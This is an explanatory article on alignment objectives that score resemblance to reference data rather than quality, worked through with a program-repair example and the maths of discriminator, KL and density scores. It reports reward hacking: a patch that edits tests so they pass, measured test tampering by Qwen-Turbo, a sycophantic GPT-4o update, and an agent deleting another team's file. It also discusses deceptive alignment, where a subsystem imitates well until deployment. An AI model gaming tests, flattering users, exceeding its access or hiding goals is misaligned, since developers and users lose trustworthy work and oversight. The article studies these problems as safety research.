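# Rewarding Typicality versus Rewarding Quality in Learned Alignment Objectives

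## Background: resemblance and quality are different things to score

An alignment objective is the score that a training algorithm maximizes so that an AI system will behave as its developers intend. Some objectives score results, such as whether a repaired program runs or whether a person preferred one answer to another. Others score resemblance, meaning how closely the system's behavior matches reference data such as human demonstrations or the output of an earlier model. Many training setups combine the two. Resemblance takes little compute to score, and scoring it can reduce cheating on a results score because many ways of cheating look little like ordinary work. But resemblance alone does not measure quality, because good behavior is sometimes unusual and ordinary behavior is often bad.

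### How a policy learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Researchers treat the system in training, called the *policy*, as a probability distribution over the possible actions or outputs in a given situation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings widely. Heating a cold room and leaving the heater off in a warm one bring more reward, so each update makes those choices more probable, and after many rounds the thermostat follows a sensible rule.

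For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Training starts from a *base model*, the language model before reinforcement learning, which can already write fluent prose and code. But no instrument measures how helpful a response is.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) fills that gap with people's opinions. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. Developers collect human judgments of the model's outputs, often as a choice between two responses. They fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because having people grade every response in training would cost far too much. OpenAI's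 InstructGPT, whose training method became standard around the time of ChatGPT, needed human comparisons on only 33,000 prompts.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the result, rather than from opinions. The program may run unit tests on code, compare a number with the known answer, or run a proof through a proof checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits training with such rewards for the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

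### Why the reward is usually a proxy

From here on, *quality* means how well a behavior does what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training requires a number, so developers use a *proxy reward*, a measurable score they hope will rise and fall with quality.

Human approval is a proxy of this kind. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and that a policy can exploit the difference. They cite an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewers and the object instead, because the two looked the same in the images.

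Researchers disagree about whether automatic checks are also proxies. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) holds in *The Verification Horizon* that any verifier people can build only approximates what they intended. For program repair, the Qwen Team has the better case. A proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, but a test suite runs a program on a finite list of inputs, and a patch can pass on all of them and fail on another. The tests can also be poor. Among programming tasks built from real code repositories, the team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the task description and others that required the program to reproduce a typo.

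*Reward hacking*, also called exploitation, means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve quality. Hard optimization tends to cause it. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that shows this. A large reward model stood in for true human preferences, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the policy was trained only against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

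The same thing happened in a released product in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version endorsed nearly anything a user told it. It had done well on offline benchmarks and ordinary testers had preferred it; only some expert testers had said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

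Newer models differ widely in how often they hack the reward. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the safety firm Gray Swan's tests across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

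### Reference data and three kinds of resemblance score

A resemblance score compares behavior with a *reference distribution*, which may be human demonstrations, a base model, or a policy that developers already trust. The *typicality* of a behavior is its probability under that distribution, so it depends on the choice of reference as much as on the behavior. For example, a clumsy line of code can be typical of a base model but rare among expert programmers.

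Three families of score put this idea to work.

- A *discriminator reward* comes from a classifier that learns, alongside the policy, to tell the policy's behavior from reference behavior. The policy earns more when the classifier rates its output as more likely to be reference behavior.
- A *KL penalty* subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference distribution. In RLHF the reference is usually the model from which training began, so the cost grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.
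- A *density-based anomaly score* comes from a probability model that developers fit to reference data. It rates an input or a behavior as more suspicious the less probable that model makes it.

### Four patches

A small example shows the difference between typicality and quality. A language model must repair a faulty program, and a test suite supplies the reward. The base model is the reference distribution. The language model can produce four kinds of patch.

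An ordinary correct patch fixes the fault the way most programmers would. An ordinary wrong patch looks just as conventional but leaves the fault in place and fails the tests. It might, for example, add a check on the line where the program crashed. A novel correct patch fixes the fault by a method that rarely appears in the reference data. The exploit leaves the program broken and alters the tests so that they pass.

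The probabilities below are invented, and they sum to one.

| Probability under the reference distribution | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | Ordinary and correct: 0.30 | Ordinary and wrong: 0.6987 |
| **Rare** | Novel and correct: 0.001 | Exploit that alters the tests: 0.0003 |

Typicality sorts the patches by row, but the designers care about the column. The most typical patch is wrong. The novel correct patch and the exploit, both in the bottom row, are hundreds of times rarer than the ordinary correct patch, so a score computed only from rarity treats them much alike. The central difficulty with rewarding resemblance is that the penalty that discourages the exploit also discourages the unexpected good repair.

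The exploit is about a third as common as the novel patch, so a cutoff at 0.0005 would reject the exploit and admit the patch. But nothing about the patches guarantees that order. If the two numbers were swapped, the same cutoff would reject the good repair and admit the exploit. These numbers are invented, and real ones can be less favorable. When the Qwen Team reviewed their Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at repair tasks, they found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them. If a reference distribution contained exploits at that rate, typicality would rank the exploit far above the novel correct patch.

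The test suite has the opposite problem. It passes the ordinary correct patch, the novel correct patch and the exploit, and rewards them equally. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze this situation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by dividing passing responses into correct ones and hacks. The expected reward depends only on how often responses pass, not on how they divide between the two groups. In the example, patches pass with probability 0.3013 at the start of training, and about one passing patch in a thousand is an exploit. Training can raise both the pass rate and the proportion of passing patches that are exploits, and the average reward would show only the higher pass rate.

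Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the hacks from the training record alone, even if that record includes every prompt, response and verdict. They assume that the check's verdicts are the only evidence of which responses are correct. A programmer who reads the patch and knows that editing the tests is not a repair has further evidence. Typicality might also provide such evidence, and much of the dispute is over how good that evidence is.

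### Objective, penalty or alarm

Resemblance can enter training in three roles, and the same score does different things in each.

Resemblance can be the whole objective, in which case the system learns to imitate. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already a dominant way to train machine learning systems, though few people described it that way. His examples were image recognizers that copied human labelers and translation systems that copied human translators. A system that imitates also reproduces the faults of whatever it copies. A policy that matched the base model in the example would produce the ordinary wrong patch about 70% of the time, and one that always chose the most typical patch would never be right. Better demonstrations help, but a correct fix that no human tried gets little credit even when the reference contains only correct human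 fixes.

Damani, Puri and colleagues measured something close to this on real bugs in *Right in the Right Way* (2026). They trained versions of one model with different rewards on 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with tests and a human fix. A discriminator reward alone taught the model to make small, human-looking edits but not to fix more programs. A reward based only on the tests raised accuracy, but the model began rewriting programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration shows the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly.

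Resemblance can also be scored through a penalty added to another reward. RLHF usually works this way: the reward model supplies the main score, and the KL penalty lowers it as the policy drifts from its starting point. Whether training favors the novel patch then depends on how heavily developers weight the penalty. If the weight is small, the reward for passing the tests can outweigh the penalty for being unusual, both for the novel patch and for the exploit. If the weight is large, the policy stays near its starting point and keeps producing the wrong patches it produced there. Some developers have stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026, contain no KL penalty to a reference model.

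Finally, the score can serve as an alarm, which leaves the reward unchanged and sends unusual behavior to a person or a second system for inspection. Out of 10,000 patches drawn from the base model in the example, an alarm set to catch everything rarer than 0.01 would go off about 13 times, ten of them for novel correct patches and three for exploits. Most of the alarms would be false, but a false alarm only takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas a mistaken penalty teaches the policy to avoid good work. This advantage disappears if developers discard every flagged patch without inspecting it, because the alarm then acts as a penalty.

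### Four views of resemblance

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with resemblance, and their positions fall into four groups. The first would keep the policy close to known behavior, because a flawed reward is least reliable far from the data it was trained on. The second would score only results, not resemblance, and work on better ways to check those results. A third group takes a more statistical view and treats typicality as evidence about quality, to be weighed with other evidence but never as a goal in itself. The fourth would check quality first and then compare only chosen properties of the output, such as the size of an edit, with reference data. A function called a *feature map* extracts these properties and discards everything else.

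## What discriminators, KL penalties and anomaly scores actually reward

The four views disagree about what resemblance is good for, but each score is a formula, and the four patches are enough to work out what it rewards. In the formulas below, ρ is the probability of a behavior under the reference distribution, π is its probability under the policy, and logarithms are natural.

### Imitation by adversarial training

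The best-known discriminator method is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They wanted a policy to learn a task from a small number of demonstrations. The obvious way is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each situation. But a small mistake can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where its predictions are worse, and so mistakes compound. GAIL compares something broader, the whole distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces. It works in a loop:

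1. The policy attempts the task, and the algorithm records each situation and action.
2. A classifier, the discriminator, trains to tell these records from the expert's.
3. The policy receives more reward where the discriminator rates its behavior as more like the expert's, and a reinforcement learning step makes that behavior more probable.
4. The policy has now changed, so the loop starts again with fresh attempts.

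Ho and Ermon took the idea from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce samples and another to detect them, and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police.

GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated physics tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning reached at most 60%. Ho and Ermon's experts were policies already trained on each task's true objective, so resembling the reference meant doing well by construction. The four patches are a harder case because most of the reference is wrong.

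### What the discriminator pays for each patch

Let D be the probability that the discriminator gives to a behavior's having come from the reference. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round; most later papers use this convention.) If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of reference and policy data, its training score for a behavior is ρ log D + π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative, ρ/D − π/(1 − D), to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

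D* = ρ / (ρ + π)

An ideal discriminator D* satisfies D*/(1 − D*) = ρ/π, where ρ is the density of the demonstrations and π is the density of the policy's outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for generated images, and the proof carries over unchanged. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, which rewards the policy with log D − log(1 − D). With an ideal discriminator, this reward equals log(ρ/π). GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D).

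Suppose training has moved the policy some distance from the base model, and it now produces the novel correct patch half the time. The last two columns show the reward each method would give.

| Patch | Reference, ρ | Policy, π | D* | AIRL reward, log(ρ/π) | GAIL reward, −log(1 − D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary and wrong | 0.6987 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 2.05 | 2.17 |
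| Novel and correct | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 |
| Exploit | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.03 |

Both methods give the highest reward to the ordinary wrong patch and the lowest to the novel correct one. The exploit is rarer in the reference than the novel patch, but it gets a higher reward because the policy produces it less often.

A discriminator rewards behavior that the policy produces less often than the reference does, rather than typicality as such. AIRL's reward for the novel patch is zero when the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts, as the base model does. The reward is −2.30 at one attempt in a hundred, −4.61 at one in ten, and −6.21 at one in two. At one in ten thousand, it would be +2.30. The reward for novel work therefore falls as the policy produces it more often, and becomes negative once the policy exceeds the reference's rate.

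Using correct human fixes as the discriminator's reference would solve part of this problem, because the ordinary wrong patch would lose its reward. The novel patch would still be rare, though, and a sample of 500 patches from the reference would have a 61% chance of not including it. Ho and Ermon recognized that, more generally, a policy required to match a finite sample exactly could never do anything missing from that sample. Neural discriminators reduce this problem because they generalize from similar examples, but they may rely on features other than correctness. For instance, when Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator on real repairs, a model trained with it learned to match the size of human edits but did not get better at fixing bugs.

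### The reward formula decides which mismatches cost most

Average AIRL's reward over everything the policy does, and the result is the negative of a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

average of log(ρ/π) under the policy = −KL(π‖ρ)

So a policy that maximizes AIRL's reward minimizes KL(π‖ρ), the *reverse* KL. GAIL's formula instead gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their average. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that, in general, the function applied to the discriminator's output determines which divergence the policy minimizes. They added a third reward, −(ρ/π) log(ρ/π), whose average is −KL(ρ‖π), the negative of the *forward* KL.

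All of these divergences reach zero only when the policy matches the reference exactly. If the reference is the base model, minimizing any of them therefore returns the policy to the base model's own mix of mostly wrong patches. At that point D* is one half everywhere, and the discriminator can no longer rank anything. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes GAIL's discriminator useless as a lasting measure of good behavior. They designed their own discriminator so that a reward function can be recovered from it after training. In the simplest version, that reward is the log-probability the expert assigns to an action, which measures typicality.

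The formulas differ in how training reaches the same goal, but researchers have found that these differences are partly incidental. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the reverse and forward versions with behavioral cloning on four simulated walking and running tasks. With four demonstrations, behavioral cloning scored −62 on the HalfCheetah task, the reverse version 8,043 and the forward version 7,924. They concluded that the gain came from matching the situations the expert visits and owed little to the direction of the divergence.

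The sign of the reward can affect what a policy learns. GAIL's reward is never negative, so in a task where the robot can fall over and end the episode, a policy collects more by staying upright longer. Some implementations instead use log D, which is always negative and so favors ending the episode sooner. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) identified this bias and proposed a correction. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) confirmed the bias in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Without the correction, GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks of variable length. With it, the advantage disappeared, so some of what had looked like imitation came from a bonus for lasting longer. The study also found that AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents and GAIL's with demonstrations from people.

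Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped the requirement that the reward correspond to a divergence. They had a language model propose about 200 reward formulas and kept those that led to the closest imitation of the expert. The best formula, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, beat GAIL's reward by 12.5% in the game used for the search and also did better on most other tasks. It corresponds to no known divergence and has no proof of convergence. The theory therefore predicts what training will converge to more reliably than it predicts which formula will train well.

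### A KL penalty is a price on rarity

A KL penalty uses the same log ratio, but next to a reward for results. The policy maximizes

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference distribution and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The charge on a single output is β log(π/π_ref), which is AIRL's reward with the sign reversed and multiplied by β. A discriminator has to estimate the ratio from samples because nobody can write down the probability that a human expert would act in a certain way. A language model computes its own probabilities, so here no discriminator is necessary.

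A few lines of algebra give the best policy. Write the reward r as β log exp(r/β) and combine the two terms. The objective becomes −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))]. The expression π_ref exp(r/β) is not a probability distribution, since it does not sum to one, but dividing it by its sum Z makes it one:

π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states exactly. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

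Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference distribution is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that an output is acceptable, and β is 1, then π* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being acceptable. They argue that this is why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

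For the patches, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing, and β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing patch by exp(5), about 148, before dividing by Z. The ordinary correct patch rises from 30% to 98.0%, and the ordinary wrong patch falls from 69.9% to 1.5%. The novel correct patch rises from 0.10% to 0.33%, and the exploit from 0.03% to 0.10%. The penalty does not remove the exploit, which becomes about three times as common as before. Because all passing patches receive the same reward, the penalty keeps their probabilities in the same proportions to one another.

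For the novel patch to become more common than the ordinary correct one, its reward has to make up for starting 300 times rarer. It must be higher by at least

0.2 × ln(300) ≈ 1.14

The exploit starts 1,000 times rarer than the ordinary correct patch, so it needs a reward lead of 0.2 × ln(1,000), or about 1.38, to become as likely. If rewards run from 0 to 1, neither lead is possible, even if the ordinary correct patch scored 0. With β = 0.02, the required leads shrink to 0.11 and 0.14, and a modest error in the reward could make the exploit more likely than the ordinary correct patch.

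As with a cutoff on typicality, swapping the two patches' invented probabilities would swap their thresholds. A KL penalty treats equally rare patches the same, whether they are rare because few programmers are clever enough to write them or because few are dishonest enough. This also limits the Bayesian reading. The prior measures how often the base model writes a patch, so 300-to-1 odds against the model writing it don't imply the same odds against its being correct.

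The KL penalty for unusual correct answers can be large. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the penalty into three parts: one for changing how often the policy is correct, one for shifting probability among the correct answers, and one for shifting it among the wrong ones. Suppose a policy always repairs the program, half the time in the ordinary way and half the time in the novel way. Its divergence from the base model is 3.36, of which 1.20 comes from becoming always correct and 2.16 from splitting evenly between the two repairs. At β = 0.2, this policy scores 0.33 on the full objective, compared with 0.30 for the base model and 0.76 for a policy that always writes the ordinary correct patch. The penalty cancels nearly all the reward gained by always being correct, mostly because the policy uses the novel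 repair half the time.

A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies for solving a problem and shows that the best policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large relative to β. At β = 0.2, the novel patch would get a share of about 1% if its reward were 0.46 higher than every other patch's, and 99% if it were 2.30 higher.

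### Reverse and forward KL

Reverse KL, the version in the usual penalty, averages the log ratio over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages the log of the inverse ratio over the reference's outputs, so the two penalize different behavior.

The policy in the discriminator table, which writes the novel patch half the time, has a reverse KL of 3.07 from the base model. The novel patch's contribution is slightly larger than this total, because the wrong patch, which the policy now neglects, contributes a small negative amount. The policy's forward KL is 1.34, almost all of it from cutting the wrong patch from 70% to 9%. The novel patch barely affects this figure because forward KL averages over the base model's behavior, where the patch has a weight of only one in a thousand. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it penalizes a policy for abandoning anything the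 reference does often. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because the policy may settle on part of what the reference does, as long as it avoids what the reference seldom does.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy under a forward penalty, π = β π_ref/(λ − r), which has no exponential. Here λ is larger than the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table compares the two penalties at β = 0.2. The first four rows assume the same reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The last two show how much extra reward one rare patch would need to become as common as the ordinary correct patch if the other rewards stayed the same.

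| | Base model | Best policy, reverse KL | Best policy, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 30% | 98.0% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary and wrong | 69.9% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| Novel and correct | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.29% |
| Exploit | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Extra reward the novel patch needs | | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Extra reward the exploit needs | | 1.38 | 0.14 |

Forward KL preserves more of the base model's bad behavior than reverse KL does, and it protects much less against rare exploits that receive too high a reward. It also penalizes novel patches with high rewards far less. It is better for preserving the policy's existing abilities, but poor at restricting the policy to outputs the base model would be likely to produce.

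This may be why experiments disagree about which direction is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task needed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its reference was a rough distribution derived from the current policy and meant to keep plausible rare words available. Matching that reference strictly would have defeated its purpose.

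### Whole outputs and single tokens

So far a patch has counted as one choice, but a language model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The patch's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL divergence between whole outputs is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

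The sum doesn't show why a patch is rare. A patch may have a probability of about 0.001 because its author made one very unusual decision and everything after that was routine, or because its author made ten unremarkable decisions in a row, each at even odds. The whole-output penalty is the same in both cases.

A penalty on the whole output and a penalty applied token by token can affect training differently, even though they add up to the same total. For example, an exploit might begin when the policy opens the test file, which programmers often do for good reasons, and continue with an edit that programmers almost never make. The whole-output penalty discourages opening the file in cases where the edit tends to follow. The token-by-token penalty discourages the edit but not the step that led to it.

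Common software sometimes implements the KL penalty in a way that doesn't match the written objective. Nobody can sum over every possible output, so developers estimate the divergence from samples and either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which training minimizes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common estimators in both positions. Of the four combinations, only the plain log ratio subtracted from the reward pushes the policy in the direction the objective calls for. When the same log ratio is added to the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it only adds noise. In experiments training language models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems, that version was unstable, and another caused training to collapse completely. The correct version performed better on both mathematics and other tasks.

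GRPO, which belongs to the most widely used family of algorithms for training with verifiable rewards, popularized the fourth combination. Shah and colleagues found that this combination trains stably but departs from the stated objective. Their formula shows that its average effect is the gradient of forward KL at each token. The estimator weights each token by π_ref/π, and tokens appear in the policy's samples with probability π, so the two factors of π cancel and leave an average over the reference. A team that writes reverse KL in its paper and uses this estimator is therefore, on average, applying a forward KL penalty at each token. If a patch were a single token, the exploit would need a lead of 0.14 over the ordinary correct patch under this penalty, instead of 1.38 under reverse KL.

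*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that a KL penalty written token by token can combine either direction of KL with text from either the policy or the reference, whereas a true forward KL between whole outputs would also take the preceding text from the reference. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a further mismatch in GRPO's penalty when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Their corrected algorithm, which also changes how updates are limited, improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to six percentage points over a strong alternative. Reports that a KL penalty helped or did not help are hard to interpret unless they say which estimator was used and where it was applied.

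### Density scores rate the common mistake as most normal

A density-based anomaly score does not depend on the policy. It is usually the negative log-probability of a behavior under the fitted model. Density models fitted to real data have their own errors, but even a perfect model of the reference would score the patches as follows.

| Patch | Reference probability | Score, −log ρ |
|---|---|---|
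| Ordinary and wrong | 0.6987 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary and correct | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Novel and correct | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Exploit | 0.0003 | 8.11 |

The wrong patch looks the most normal of the four.

A density score is a worse reward than a discriminator or a KL penalty. Those compare the policy with the reference, so they reward a behavior less as the policy produces more of it, and the policy gains nothing by overshooting the reference. The density score of a behavior stays the same however often the policy produces it, so a policy trained only to lower the score would write the ordinary wrong patch every time. In the earlier formulas, reverse KL equals the average density score minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. Subtracting entropy is what makes reverse KL reward spread, which the density score alone doesn't do.

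Anomaly scores also depend on length, because a density model scores exact text, while the table treats each patch as a category. An unremarkable patch of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total score of 21. A 20-token exploit whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 scores only 7, so it looks more normal. Dividing by length corrects the order, giving 0.11 per token for the long patch and 0.36 for the exploit. But averaging can hide a single unlikely decision. One with a probability of 0.0003 adds only 0.008 to the per-token score of a 1,000-token patch.

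### The most probable point is not a typical sample

When data has many dimensions, the most probable point under a model need not be a good example of that data. In a standard Gaussian with many dimensions, for instance, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie far from it.

A set of 1,000 independent measurements, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, can be treated as one point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The probability density is highest at the origin, where every measurement is exactly average, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 31.6 units away. This is because the squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared measurements, each of which averages 1, so the distance is nearly always close to the square root of 1,000. The chance that a sample falls within 25 units of the origin is less than one in 10²⁰.

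The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density in the shell, but the region near the origin has so much less volume than the shell that samples almost never fall there. A real sample has an anomaly score of about 1,419, give or take 22, while the origin has a score of 919. If only high scores trigger an alarm, the origin counts as the most normal point, even though a point with that score is very unlikely to have come from the distribution.

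In information theory, the *typical set* of a distribution contains the outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to its average value, the entropy. For long sequences of independent draws, almost all the probability lies in this set, but the single most probable sequence is often outside it. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that result would suspect that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's single most likely output is often of poor quality.

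A test for the typical set therefore flags scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high. Patches from the base model score 0.62 on average. A policy that always wrote the ordinary wrong patch would average 0.36, which over 100 patches is nearly six standard deviations too low, so the test would catch it. A density alarm would give the same policy the best possible rating. But a policy that wrote wrong patches 70% of the time, in the same proportions as the base model, would also average 0.62 and pass the typical-set test.

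## The case for staying close to known behavior

One reason to keep a policy close to known behavior is that a flawed reward is unreliable on anything unlike its training data. For example, a reward model that has compared thousands of ordinary patches has little basis for scoring one that rewrites the tests. Supporters of this view can accept that known behavior is flawed, because its flaws are also known. A software team already has ways to catch the ordinary wrong patches its programmers write all the time, but it may have no defense against an exploit that nobody has seen before. On this view, avoiding such exploits is worth losing some good novel patches.

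### Why an imitator of humans might be safe

The boldest version of this argument is in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction, however advanced it became. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. Greater capability makes an imitator more accurate, so it should make this outcome less likely. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which get better at finding plans no person would try as they become more capable. They want regulators to restrict those agents and leave imitators largely alone.

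Most of the objections they answer involve something inside the imitator taking control of it. They discuss *deceptive alignment* at greatest length, a scenario Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training a large network to imitate people might produce a subsystem that plans toward a goal of its own. If the subsystem understood that training changes the network whenever its output differs from what a human did, it would have a reason to let the network imitate well until deployment, then pursue its own goal. During training, nobody could distinguish this network from an honest imitator by its outputs.

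The first of Cohen and Hutter's two replies is that the subsystem does not need the beliefs that the scenario requires. During training, the network produces a prediction, receives a small correction, and starts again. A subsystem with a simpler model, covering only this brief computation, can do its job as well as one that models a computer on Earth with a future.

Their second reply is that the subsystem could not protect itself even if it had those beliefs. Some other part of the network must predict what a human would do, and the subsystem contributes only its approval during training, which a constant "yes" could replace. Training adjusts the parameters to improve prediction, so it should gradually remove the subsystem or repurpose its parameters.

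Cohen and Hutter concede that the second reply is not decisive, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the planner and the imitator share parameters. The first reply also looks less secure for language models, which now learn from text describing how developers train and deploy them. Cohen and Hutter answer a similar objection by arguing that knowing about the world is different from modeling one's own choices as acting on it, and that this extra link makes a model more complex. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what training tends to find, and they offer no experiments to support it.

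The argument also applies only to pure imitators. A language model trained first on human text and then on a proxy reward is no longer a pure imitator, and a KL penalty only partly restores the resemblance. And the argument assumes that machines can imitate people well, which Christiano doubted for tasks where human and machine abilities differ.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a related result. Earlier theory assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a self-driving car got a new body after every crash. Their imitator learns while acting in a world that never resets. At each step it does the following:

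1. It weights many candidate models of the demonstrator by how well they predicted the demonstrator's past choices, and keeps the most plausible ones.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
3. It samples an action using those lowest probabilities. They usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

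If two models of a programmer remain plausible, and one gives the exploit a probability of 0.0003 while the other gives it zero, then the imitator will never produce the exploit on its own. More generally, Cohen and colleagues proved that when an event would have been unlikely under the demonstrator, there is a limit on how likely the imitator can make it, and nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. They also proved that the imitator's requests for help become rare.

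They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agency whose clients quit if restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. The proof requires the candidates to include a true model of the demonstrator. This is easy to arrange in a toy problem, but it is hard to check when the demonstrator is a real person.

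### Quantilizers

An imitator can at best match its demonstrator, and developers usually want something better. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to allow a measured amount of optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which works in four steps:

1. Start with a reference distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
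2. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Choose among them at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

When q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that the reference ever takes.

The safety bound follows from the third step. The actions that remain have a total probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to sum to one again. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

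Q(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q

A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the reference does. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it causes, so it is also at most 1/q times that of the reference. Designers don't need to know what the harms are, provided the reference rarely causes them. With q = 0.01, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rises to at most one in ten thousand. The bound also limits benefits, so a good action's probability can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.1. Taylor showed that no other method within this bound achieves a higher expected proxy reward, since a quantilizer gives the best-ranked actions all the probability the bound permits.

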